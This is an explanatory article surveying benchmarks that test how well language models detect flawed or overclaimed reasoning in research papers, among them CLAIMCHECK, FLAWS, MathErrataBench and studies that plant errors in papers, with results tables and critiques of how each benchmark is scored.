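Models do worst at verification, which Ou and colleagues attribute mainly to generic criticism. The clearest sign is that o1's alpha for "insufficient evidence" fell from 0.71 when it could read the reviewer's complaint to 0.09 when it could not. Some fall is inevitable, since classifying a complaint is easier than thinking of one, but a fall to almost zero means that o1 had labelled well by reading the reviewer's words and not by judging the paper.

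A model's criticism can differ from the human reviewer's without necessarily being a bad one, as Ou and colleagues acknowledge. A claim can have several faults, and a second human reviewer might well have raised a different one. Ou and colleagues state in the abstract of *CLAIMCHECK* that models underperform human experts on this task, but no human did it. Some of the 41 papers have more than one review, so they could have estimated a human score by checking how often two reviewers who dispute the same claim raise the same problem. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the models' match rate of 19% is poor or close to the best anyone could do.

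GPT-4o also did much of the scoring. It rewrote each reviewer's complaint to address a single claim, added evidence from the paper, and then judged whether the model's criticism matched the rewritten complaint. Ou and colleagues looked at some of the criticisms by hand but don't report how often people agreed with GPT-4o's judgments.

The benchmark can't measure false alarms, so a model that objected to every sentence it read would not be penalized. Every claim in the verification task is one that a reviewer had disputed, and Ou and colleagues' prompt tells the model that the claim definitely has at least one weakness.

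Wrong links are harder to assess. In CLAIMCHECK, both models and people scored low at finding the disputed claim. The gap between them was wider in CLAIM-BENCH, where the best model reached an F1 of 0.47 for evidence and human annotators reached 0.66. Neither benchmark follows an error from one step to the next, so they don't show how many of the vague criticisms began with a passage the model never found. Searching separately for each claim may help with missed evidence, but a model that has the right table and still writes "more evidence is needed" has to get better at identifying the missing experiment.

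### No results for 2026 models

Neither benchmark appears to have a published rerun with 2026 models. The models tested date from 2025 at the latest, and several were already old when the papers came out at conferences in November and December 2025, so their scores are poor evidence of what current systems can do. For overclaims, the closest substitute is MathErrataBench, which tests newer models on claims that their authors later corrected.

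Researchers have instead built new benchmarks. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, treats complaints from real reviews and planted errors as complementary ways to test a reviewer, and puts CLAIMCHECK in the first group. *Peerify* (2026) takes 800 statements from reviews of NeurIPS and ICLR submissions and tests whether a model can tell if the paper supports them. This task is similar to assigning the validity label in CLAIMCHECK, which both models and experts did badly. It checks the evidence for the reviewer's claims rather than, as is usual, the paper's.

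*Peerispect* (2026) has the same aim and uses two test sets. One consists of real reviewers' statements. The other contains only claims that the paper is certain to support, so a checker that approved everything would get a perfect score. CLAIMCHECK has the opposite problem, because it would not penalize a checker that objected to everything. A fair test of verification would mix sound and disputed claims from the same papers without telling the model which were which.

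## Papers altered so that the conclusions no longer follow

CLAIM-BENCH and CLAIMCHECK depend on people to decide which passages or criticisms are right, and those people often disagreed. Researchers can avoid relying on these judgments by changing a sound paper so that a conclusion no longer follows from the results. They then know what is wrong and where, and they still have the sound version for comparison. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) used this method with 133 papers to test twelve automated reviewers, and found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers responded to the introduced flaws.

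### From method to finding

Dycke and Gurevych call the reasoning that links a paper's method to its findings its research logic. The method produces results, the authors draw conclusions from them, and one or more conclusions support a finding, which is the paper's claimed contribution. A finding is sound only if every conclusion it rests on is sound and those conclusions together are enough to support it. Likewise, a conclusion is sound only if the results it rests on are sound and together are enough to support it. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

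In the car-repair paper, the results are the rates of 20% and 1%, which fairly support the conclusion that this one model gave more harmful answers than the control. The finding, "fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful", would need further conclusions that the paper doesn't have. Dycke and Gurevych describe this kind of gap as overclaiming.

A reviewer needs much outside knowledge only to judge the method. It can check the other steps using the paper alone, so if it misses a break in one of them, a lack of knowledge about the field is probably not the reason.

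### Breaking the chain

All the papers had passed peer review at ACL, EMNLP, NeurIPS or ICLR. GPT-4o-mini extracted the research logic of each one and then damaged it in up to three separate copies:

- To damage a finding, it turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition.
- To damage a conclusion, it added an outcome that the experiments had not produced.
- To damage a result, it weakened or reversed the result but kept the conclusion that relied on it.

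For the car-repair paper, the conclusion edit might add that harmful answers rose even further in a larger model that the team never tested. The result edit might change 20% to 2% in the table and leave the abstract unchanged. The result edit keeps the claim the same while changing the evidence, a comparison missing from RIGOURATE's case study.

GPT-4o-mini also carried each change through the text, tables and captions so the paper still read naturally. This produced 391 damaged copies. As controls, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 copies with harmless edits, which switched between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes or rearranged the layout.

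Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of the damaging edits and judged that 90% of them harmed the paper's soundness. But on the edits that several of them rated, their agreement was only 0.20, where 0 is no better than tossing a coin. For a yes-or-no question, this means they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. They were unsure, for example, whether inserting the word "significant" made a false statistical claim. Some edits may therefore have done so little damage that a good reviewer would have ignored them.

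### One altered sentence

One of the papers presents Spoken-LLM, a system that takes a person's speaking style into account when it replies. The original conclusion is that Spoken-LLM does better than text-only baselines and earlier speech methods. The altered copy has the same experiments, but its conclusion is that Spoken-LLM does better than all existing models built on the same underlying language model.

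A sound reviewer should have written something like: "The paper claims to beat all existing models, but it compares the system only with text-only baselines and earlier speech methods. Please limit the claim to those comparisons or add the missing ones." With a comment this specific, the authors could fix the sentence in a minute, so a reviewer who noticed the problem could reasonably leave the score unchanged. Dycke and Gurevych allow for this by looking at average changes over many papers and examining the reviews' text as well as their scores.

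### How the reviews changed

Nine of the twelve reviewers were general-purpose models prompted to write a review, in some cases with the conference's guidelines added. They used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two models from DeepSeek. Of the other three, TreeReviewer divides the task into a tree of questions, while Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer use models that their developers fine-tuned on peer reviews.

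Dycke and Gurevych measured the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score in each review. They then subtracted the values for the original paper's review from those for the altered copy's review. After a damaging edit, a good reviewer should write more about soundness, make fewer positive statements and give a lower score. After a harmless edit, none of these should change much.

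Dycke and Gurevych then tested whether the damaging edits had a different effect from the harmless ones, using a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression that accounts for several copies coming from the same paper. They ran 36 tests, one for each of the twelve reviewers on each of three measures, and corrected the p-values for multiple testing. Two p-values were below 0.05 before the correction, about as many as chance would produce (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), and none were below 0.05 after it.

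The table shows the corrected p-values for eight of the reviewers and for the "oracle", an artificial reviewer described below. The effect size is the average change after damaging edits minus the average change after harmless edits, divided by the standard deviation after harmless edits. It is averaged over the three measures.

| Reviewer | Effect size | p: soundness comments | p: positive statements | p: score |
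|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.702 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.126 | 0.842 | 0.705 | 0.420 |
| GPT-4.1, general prompt | 0.078 | 0.842 | 0.303 | 0.380 |
| Phi-4, general prompt | 0.072 | 0.842 | 0.153 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.063 | 0.842 | 0.773 | 0.415 |
| DeepSeek-14B, general prompt | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.068 | 0.670 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.042 | 0.842 | 0.727 | 0.420 |
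| TreeReviewer | 0.040 | 0.842 | 0.303 | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek-V3, general prompt | 0.018 | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.714 |

The effect size ignores direction, so even a reviewer that responded at random would have an effect size above zero, roughly 0.04 to 0.05 with this many copies. The twelve reviewers averaged 0.057.

These results rule out a reviewer that usually detects the flaw and lowers the paper's score for it, but not one that does so occasionally. Suppose a reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of one point after harmless edits, and it takes off one point whenever it detects a flaw. If it detects the flaw in 10% of papers, its average score falls by a tenth of a standard deviation, which a test of this size would usually miss. Dycke and Gurevych conclude that the reviewers "clearly lack this skill", which is a stronger claim than non-significant differences can support.

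The oracle was meant to show that the test works. For each copy, it paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and, if the copy was damaged, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The test detected this easily, but the oracle's reviews varied far less than any real reviewer's. After a harmless edit, the oracle's reviews shared 96% of their points with the original review, compared with 27% to 57% for the real reviewers for which Dycke and Gurevych report this figure. Adding the same comment to freshly written reviews would have been a more demanding check, because those reviews vary more.

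### FLAWS: asking for the error directly

A model that writes a full review may notice an error and leave it out. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking models only to locate errors. It started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each listed a paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrote part of the paper to undermine it. Each model then discarded the errors that it considered too easy or was able to find in a fresh session. About a third of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT 5's got through this filter and the conversion to PDF. The benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each.

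The models under test read the PDF and listed up to ten passages with suspected errors, most serious first. The table shows how often those passages included the planted error.

| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
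| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These scores probably understate how many planted errors the models would find in general, because the filter kept only errors missed by the model that planted them.

The scoring, on the other hand, can be generous. One paper is about collusion rings, groups of reviewers who bid to review each other's submissions. It claims that colluders can get up to 30% of the assignments they want without detection. In the original, a bid doubles a reviewer's match score for a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1, which would make the colluders much less successful than the paper claims. Grok 4 got credit for finding this error because the sixth of the seven passages it listed contained the altered formula. It gave no explanation, so it may have picked the passage because of something else in that sentence. The list of correct passages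 also included sentences that only state the 30% result, so a model could match one by quoting the paper's main claims.

Xi and colleagues had people check the automatic scoring, and their judgements agreed closely with it (alpha = 0.93). This is good evidence that the scoring recognises the right passage, but not that the model understood what was wrong with the passage.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

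Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that the errors they planted probably differ from those in real papers. Planted errors could be easier to find. Authors who overclaim often do so consistently from title to conclusion, but an edit can leave sentences elsewhere that still describe the original finding, and a reviewer can catch the contradiction without thinking about the evidence. Planted errors could also be harder to find, because each may be one inflated sentence in an otherwise careful paper. Litvak (2026) points out in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so researchers can't correct for the difference by giving common errors more weight.

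Planted errors make it possible to measure a checker's recall because the right answers are known in advance. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on published AI papers. Its researchers could verify by hand which of the 316 reported mistakes were real, but they had no list of the mistakes that the checker had missed. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers.

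A planted overclaim is less certain to be a real error than a wrong sign in an equation. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 planted errors, of which 33 were clearly errors. The seven doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims. This fits the low agreement among Dycke and Gurevych's annotators.

Dycke and Gurevych also argue that a reviewer unaffected by planted flaws will fail on real papers, while success on planted flaws doesn't guarantee success on real ones. The second claim is right, but the first is too strong, because a reviewer might ignore one inflated sentence and still object to a paper whose whole argument goes beyond its evidence.

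Planted errors are better for comparing reviewers than for estimating what share of real overclaims a reviewer would catch. Errors that authors later corrected, like those in MathErrataBench, are more useful for that estimate.

### Newer models

There appear to be no published results for 2026 models on FLAWS, and only partial results on the papers that Dycke and Gurevych altered. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested reviewing systems on 115 of those altered papers and counted how often each system mentioned the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. Three existing systems, running on the large open model Qwen3.5-397B, mentioned 15% to 21% of the errors. The ProReviewer model, which is much smaller and was trained for the task, mentioned 27%. It keeps a log of the paper's claims, marks each one as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and updates the log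 as it reads.

These rates are compatible with the earlier result, because a reviewer that mentions one flaw in five may barely change its average score. But Fang and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers made the same criticism of the undamaged papers, so some of the matches may be criticisms they make of many papers. The three systems using Qwen3.5-397B did worst on damaged findings, the edits closest to overclaims. They mentioned 9% or 10% of those, compared with 16% to 27% of the damaged results and conclusions. ProReviewer mentioned 24% of the damaged findings.

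The leading commercial models of 2026 score higher on other sets of planted errors. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of them. It made about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were false alarms. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. One was the deletion of the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures. Overclaims about scope pose a similar problem.

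Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81% of those in the machine-learning papers. Detailed instructions helped some models much more than others. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% after a one-sentence request for a referee report and 37% with 978 lines of instructions, while GPT-5.5 found about 61% either way. Most of the planted errors concerned mathematics, numbers or citations, so the scores are little guide to how well the models detect overclaiming. Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review unaltered copies, and most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. But that rate excludes objections open to interpretation, which would include many complaints about overclaiming.

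*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some of the newest models can judge if an experiment could support its intended claim. The researchers wrote up experiments from published machine-learning papers as plans, then made a second version of each with a flaw, such as changing two things at once so that nobody could tell which one caused the result. A model succeeded on a pair only if it picked the sounder plan in both orders. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of the 1,858 pairs, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9%. A human check suggested that about 14% of the pairs were invalid, so even a perfect judge might score only about 90%.

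The comparison is easier than reviewing a paper because the two plans differ in only about 2% of their text and the model doesn't have to search for the flaw. But Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for other models. When models chose the flawed plan, they sometimes praised it as more specific or more conventional. One model identified that a plan leaked information it should have kept out, but chose that plan because it disclosed the leak.

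## MathErrataBench: overclaims that authors later corrected

Authors who find a mistake in their arXiv preprint can post a corrected version, and the old version stays public. Comparing the two shows which statements the authors changed. The K2 Team (2026) used such corrections to build MathErrataBench, which tests how well language models find problems in mathematics papers. The rest of their paper, *K2-Horizon*, describes six language models they developed at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

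MathErrataBench has 200 preprints with 717 known issues, 224 of which are overclaims. The team located most of the issues through the authors' corrections. These are mistakes that real authors made, not planted errors, and in most cases the author, who knows the paper better than any annotator, decided that something needed changing. But authors have little reason to correct an overclaim that flatters their work, so the benchmark may contain few overclaims of this kind.

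### Issues, severity and typos

Each model receives the full source text of a preprint and returns a list of issues, each with a location, an explanation, a severity and a target. The target can be a formal result (such as a theorem or lemma), a prose claim, an algorithm or something else. Most of the papers are in numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximating solutions to mathematical problems.

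An issue is a single underlying defect that makes part of the paper false, ill-defined, incomplete or unsupported, for a concrete reason that a reader can see in the paper. Its severity depends on how much work the repair would take:

- A minor issue has a short, routine repair that does not weaken any substantive claim.
- A moderate issue needs a new argument of some difficulty or a limited weakening, but the repaired claims are still comparable to the originals.
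- A serious issue needs an essentially new proof or a major mathematical loss, or has no supported repair at all.

The importance of the affected result does not matter, so an error in a main theorem can be minor.

Typos do not count as issues. A mistake is a typo only if a reader with the expected background can work out the one possible correction from the source, without repairing an argument or weakening a claim. The length of the correction doesn't matter. For example, one theorem in the benchmark claims an error of order h⁴ for a numerical method with step size h, but expanding the formula gives only h³. The correction changes one digit, but the mistake is not a typo because the corrected theorem is weaker. Halving the step size would divide the error by 8 instead of 16.

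This theorem is one of 93 formal results stated more strongly than their proofs support. The other 131 overclaims are in the prose. That is also the total number of issues in the benchmark that target a prose claim, so the team seems to have counted every prose issue as an overclaim, though some may be ordinary false statements.

### A promise of superlinear convergence

One overclaim in the text is about an iterative method, which improves an initial guess step by step. The method has a regularization parameter, a number that typically makes each step more stable. According to the text, shrinking this parameter gives superlinear local convergence, but the analysis proves only a linear rate for each fixed value of the parameter.

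"Local" means that the rate holds once the guess is close enough to the solution. If eₖ is the error after k steps, the two rates are:

linear: eₖ₊₁ ≤ q × eₖ, for some fixed q below 1

superlinear: eₖ₊₁ ÷ eₖ approaches 0 as k grows

Suppose the error starts at 1. A linear method that halves the error at each step takes 20 steps to get it below one millionth. A superlinear method that divides the error by 2, then by 4, then by 8, and so on, takes 6.

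A linear rate for each fixed value of the parameter does not imply the faster rate as the parameter shrinks. For example, if q were 0.5 for every value, the theorem would be true, but the method would still need 20 steps however small the parameter became. To support the sentence, the authors would have to prove that q approaches 0 as the parameter shrinks, and that the guess stays close enough to the solution for the rate to apply, since the required closeness may also depend on the parameter.

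The sentence could still be true, since shrinking a parameter of this kind gives superlinear convergence in some well-known methods. A model might therefore accept the claim because it is familiar. A good reviewer would quote the sentence, point out that the theorem covers only fixed values, and suggest either claiming a linear rate or proving the missing steps. If superlinear convergence was a substantive claim, weakening it to a linear rate would make the issue at least moderate by the benchmark's definitions.

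### Overclaims in theorems and in the text

On average, the eleven models that the K2 Team tested found 55% of the theorems that overstate their proofs, but only 35% of the overclaims in the text. The two groups contain 93 and 131 issues, respectively, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Overclaims as a whole were about as easy to find as other issues, with an average recall of 43% for the two groups combined and 45% for all 717 issues.

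*K2-Horizon* reports theorem overclaims only as an average across models. In the table, "formal results" also includes broken proof steps and missing assumptions. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of the known issues.

| Model | All issues | Serious issues | Formal results | Prose claims | Strict recovery | Papers reviewed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4 | 95.7 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 12.0% |
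| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 83.0 | 60.1 | 36.6 | 22.5 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8 | 80.9 | 61.3 | 45.0 | 30.1 | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 58.4 | 36.6 | 26.4 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5 | 89.4 | 57.1 | 42.0 | 25.2 | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8 | 68.1 | 55.0 | 38.9 | 26.5 | 8.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 36.8 | 63.8 | 41.0 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 6.0% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 35.7 | 55.3 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 15.5 | 5.0% |
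| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 57.4 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 13.8 | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7 | 57.4 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 15.8 | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6 | 53.2 | 27.9 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 2.0% |

Recall on prose claims ranges from 7.6% for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 74.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 45.0%, so every model except Astra missed more than half of these overclaims. The comparison is not entirely even, because Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort and the others at their maximum. Of the 131 prose overclaims, 21 were missed by every model, a higher share than for any other kind of issue. The only serious issue that every model missed was also a prose claim.

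One likely reason for the gap is the distance between a claim and its support. A theorem usually has its proof directly below it, and a model can catch the h⁴ error by expanding a formula. To catch the superlinear claim, the model has to compare a sentence in the text with a theorem that may be many pages away and notice that the theorem leaves out a case. Proof assistants such as Lean would not help here because they check only formal proofs, not the surrounding text. An author who wanted to overclaim would therefore be less likely to be caught doing it in the introduction than in a theorem.

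Some models may also detect overclaims in the text but not report them. Astra reports about 15 issues per paper, while the others report between 2 and 7. A model that reports few issues might include only broken proofs. This could explain why Astra's recall is only 5 points lower on prose claims than on formal results, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is 24 points lower. But Astra may just be better at reading prose. Asking every model for the same number of issues would help distinguish these explanations.

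Severity could also explain part of the gap. The models found 71% of the serious issues on average, so we would expect lower recall on overclaims in the text if most of them are minor. *K2-Horizon* does not break down severity by kind of issue.

### Why so few reviews are perfect

Strict recovery counts an issue only if the model also gives the right severity and target and, for a formal result, identifies the result by the right label. Under this rule, Astra's score falls from 77.4% to 42.0%. Astra found every known issue in 46% of the papers, but met the strict standard for every issue in only 12%.

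These shares are low partly because the checker has to find every issue in a paper. A checker that finds each of four unrelated issues 77% of the time will find all four in only about 36% of papers. The strict standard also depends on judgement, because mathematicians could disagree about whether a repair is a limited weakening or a major loss. *K2-Horizon* does not report how often people would agree on severity. Ordinary recall is the more useful measure for overclaims, because authors still learn what to fix if a model correctly explains the problem with the superlinear claim but marks it as minor instead of moderate.

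The benchmark also does not penalize reported errors that match none of the known issues, so a review with a dozen false alarms can still count as perfect.

### Three thousand reports from Astra

The K2 Team did not penalize extra reports because its list of issues is incomplete. A paper may contain errors that its authors never noticed, and a model should not lose points for finding them. But the team acknowledges that this rule favors models that report more issues.

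Astra made about 15 reports per paper, or some 3,000 in total, while the papers have an average of 3.6 known issues each. It found 555 of the 717 known issues. If each of these took one report, about 12 reports per paper matched no known issue. Because the unmatched reports could all be false alarms or all be real errors that nobody had corrected, Astra's precision could be anywhere from about 19% to 100%.

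In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) also collected mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed errors (100 papers with 109 errors), but they counted every unmatched report as a false alarm, which gives an upper limit on the number of false alarms. Eight combined runs of GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the known errors and produced several unmatched reports per paper. Adding runs tends to raise recall and lower precision, so Astra's recall is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its reports are wrong.

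Measuring false alarms directly requires a complete list of errors. Barkallah and colleagues approximated one with 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed, keeping only proofs on which the referees agreed. One run of the team's method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the referees' 24 errors with a precision of 77%, so roughly one reported error in four was wrong. Sixteen proofs are too few for a firm estimate, and the referees may have missed errors.

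In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues on unaltered papers, the leading systems' false-alarm rate depended heavily on the subject of the objection. Objections about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics papers and 67% of the time in machine-learning papers. General objections, such as a conflict between the abstract and the results, were false only 3% of the time. Objections to overclaims in the text would probably count as general, though the 3% rate excludes any that are open to interpretation.

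If mathematicians checked a random sample of 100 of Astra's unmatched reports, the K2 Team could estimate the share of all unmatched reports that are false alarms to within about 10 percentage points.

### The judge and the corrected versions

GPT-5.6 Luna judged which reports matched a known issue. OpenAI makes Luna, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the K2 Team has not measured whether Luna favours OpenAI's models. Such favouritism is unlikely to explain all of Astra's lead, because it should also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored below Claude Opus 5.5 on prose claims. Loose matching would be a bigger concern, because a list of 15 reports gives the judge more chances to accept a loose match.

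Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether reviews had detected planted errors. The three agreed in 93.5% of cases, which suggests that the choice of judge may not matter much when matching a report to a known error. The result may not hold for overclaims, where two reports can criticise the same sentence for different reasons.

The corrected papers are also public, so a model trained on a corrected version might recognise the mistake without having to work it out, which would raise its recall. Zubeldia and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing papers posted after the knowledge cutoff of every model they used.

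### From theorems to experiments

*To Err Is Human* points out that an AI paper usually combines mathematical derivations, algorithms, experiments and claims about performance. MathErrataBench mainly tests derivations and algorithms, so its recall figures may not hold for experiments and performance claims. Recall can also vary a lot between fields, even with the same model and instructions. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions found 53% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 72% in machine-learning papers.

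The difficulty with claims in the text probably does carry over. The car-repair team's sentence "fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful" has much the same fault as the superlinear claim, because it makes a claim about many cases from evidence about one. In both papers, a checker has to compare a broad sentence with narrower support elsewhere. Most of the systems that Fang and colleagues tested on altered papers also did worst on damaged findings.

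Barkallah and colleagues' method for checking proofs might help with this. A model rewrites a proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them one at a time. In one proof, an earlier result showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later step treated this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker caught the error once the two statements were side by side. For the car-repair paper, the premises would be one model, one set of examples and one training run, and the conclusion would be about models in general. Barkallah and colleagues expect the approach to work in empirical science, but they have tested it only on mathematics.

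Deciding how much evidence is enough will be harder for empirical papers than for mathematical ones. A proof either covers a changing parameter or it doesn't, but no fixed number of models justifies writing "makes models harmful". One expert might accept three models from two developers, while another might ask for ten. Authors' corrections would therefore be a less reliable answer key for empirical papers, because an author may weaken a sentence only to satisfy a cautious reviewer.

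Interpretive claims such as "the model has acquired a harmful goal" are even further from what the benchmark tests. Checking such a claim requires thinking of other explanations, which is a different skill from finding a gap in a proof about convergence rates. Even Astra's 74% on prose claims is therefore weak evidence of how often it would object to this one.

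## Agreement between automated and human reviewers

With planted errors or authors' corrections, researchers know which errors a reviewer should find. Most papers have neither, so researchers often compare automated reviews with human ones instead. These comparisons can measure agreement, preference or correctness, and a reviewer can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Suppose an automated reviewer of the car-repair paper objects that the team tested only one model. It agrees with the human reviewers if one of them made the same objection. Authors or editors might prefer its review because it is clearer or more thorough. The objection is correct only if the paper reports tests of a single model and claims something about models in general.

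### How often human reviewers make the same points

In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers without communicating, and they reached different acceptance decisions on 23% of them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, compared the individual points the committees made about the 298 papers with public reviews. A language model, Grok 4.5, split the reviews into 23,920 statements and looked for matches between the committees. A strict match requires two statements to make the same point at the same level of detail, while a loose match allows one to be more specific. For example, the complaint that a paper used only one dataset and one task loosely matches a request to add a particular second task.

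The other committee made a loosely matching point for 34.3% of reviewers' statements and a strictly matching one for 11.9%. Overall judgements, such as calling a technique incremental, recurred more often (40.4%) than points a reader could check against the paper (30.9%).

This does not mean that most of the points were wrong, because a paper can have far more faults than one committee has time to mention. The reviewers of a typical paper, usually seven or eight people, raised 27 distinct issues, and 81% of issues came from only one person. Liu and colleagues estimated how many more issues would appear if the conference kept adding reviewers. They used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

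estimated total = issues raised + ((m − 1) ÷ m) × f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1))

Here m is the number of reviewers, f₁ the number of issues that exactly one reviewer raised, and f₂ the number that exactly two raised. If eight reviewers raise 27 issues, 22 of them once and 3 of them twice, the formula gives an estimate of about 50 more issues that nobody has raised. The median estimate for the NeurIPS papers was about 90 issues in total, of which one reviewer raises about 6% and a committee about 18%.

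An automated reviewer as good as a second human committee would therefore still miss most of the first committee's points. This is a rough form of the human baseline that CLAIMCHECK lacked, although that benchmark gave models the claim a reviewer had disputed.

### How often the human criticisms are right

Liu and colleagues also had Grok 4.5 check 7,747 statements about 101 of the papers. To refute a statement, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program confirmed that the quotation was there. To uphold a statement that something was missing, the model had to search for it using at least three terms and find nothing. The model refuted 15.0% of the statements and upheld 28.9%, so it refuted 34.2% of those with a clear verdict. It judged the rest partly right, unclear or impossible to settle from the paper.

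However, the model checked the final published paper, not the submission the reviewers had read. If a reviewer complained that the car-repair paper had no control model and the authors then added one, the checker would find the control and refute a complaint that was correct when the reviewer made it. Of the 1,164 refuted statements, 89% were complaints that something was missing. If authors had added the missing material in all these cases, the share of statements that were wrong when the reviewers made them would fall from 15% to under 2%. Liu and colleagues could not obtain the submissions, so they can't tell how much of the 15% comes from revisions.

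The 34% is also skewed because the checker could uphold only complaints about something missing. A correct complaint about a wrong number in a table would get a verdict of "partial" or "unclear". Leaving these correct criticisms out of the clear verdicts makes the refuted share look larger.

The team tested the checker by turning 25 sentences from one paper into complaints that the paper had omitted them. The checker should refute these complaints for that paper and uphold them for an unrelated one, and it did so in 48 of 50 cases. Real complaints are often much less clear-cut, as *Peerify* shows with its 800 statements from reviews. Two people labelled 300 of these as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa about 0.96). Five models that retrieved passages from the paper before answering were right only 23% to 34% of the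 time, while always answering "partially supported" would have been right 36% of the time.

These models are smaller than Grok 4.5, and the source of the labels is also part of the problem. The main set of labels in *Peerify* is based on the discussion between authors and reviewers, including what the authors conceded or disputed. Another set, for the same 800 statements, is based only on the paper. The two sets agree on 175 statements, or 22%, when chance would give about 20%. Judging whether a criticism is right from the discussion can therefore lead to a very different result from judging it from the paper, even though the same two models first drafted both sets of labels.

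In the study by Liu and colleagues, the checker refuted criticisms that both committees had raised about as often as criticisms that only one had raised, so agreement between people did not make a criticism more reliable. But agreement strongly affected what the area chairs, the senior reviewers, wrote in their decision notes. The notes included 6% of the criticisms that one reviewer had raised and 57% of those that three or more had raised. Whether the checker had upheld or refuted a criticism made no clear difference to whether the notes included it.

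### Using a checklist to increase agreement

Liu and colleagues then tried to make reviews depend less on who writes them by giving every reviewer the same checklist. They measured the error of a committee's average score like this:

error = variance between reviewers ÷ number of reviewers + bias²

A checklist reduces variance because everyone looks for the same problems. It can also add bias by drawing attention away from problems not on it.

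The team grouped past criticisms into checklists of different lengths. Reviews of any two papers can agree on a very broad item, such as whether the baselines are adequate, so the team subtracted the agreement between reviews of different papers from the agreement between reviews of the same paper. The difference was largest with 100 items, of the lengths tried. At that length, two reviews of the same NeurIPS paper agreed on 16.2% of points, and reviews of different papers agreed on 6.1%.

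In simulated reviews by a language model, the 100-item checklist reduced the error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. Error was measured against the average score from nearly 50 simulated reviewers, so it would not reflect an overclaim that all of them missed. In a small human study, 20 people each ranked two sets of three papers. They put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without a checklist and 22% with one that Grok had filled in. The correct order came from the papers' original NeurIPS scores, so the human study also measured agreement with other reviewers.

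### Agreement on scores

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared automated and human scores for 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main conferences on language processing. About a third of the papers were rejected. Six models reviewed every paper with each of five prompts, giving an overall score from 1 to 5. Some prompts asked the model to look for overclaiming.

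The table shows the correlation between the models' scores and human scores, and the average error, meaning the distance from the average human score. The "best prompt" is the one with the highest correlation for each model.

| Reviewer | Correlation: all prompts | Correlation: best prompt | Error: all prompts | Error: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.281 | 0.385 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
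| GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.381 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.240 | 0.306 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
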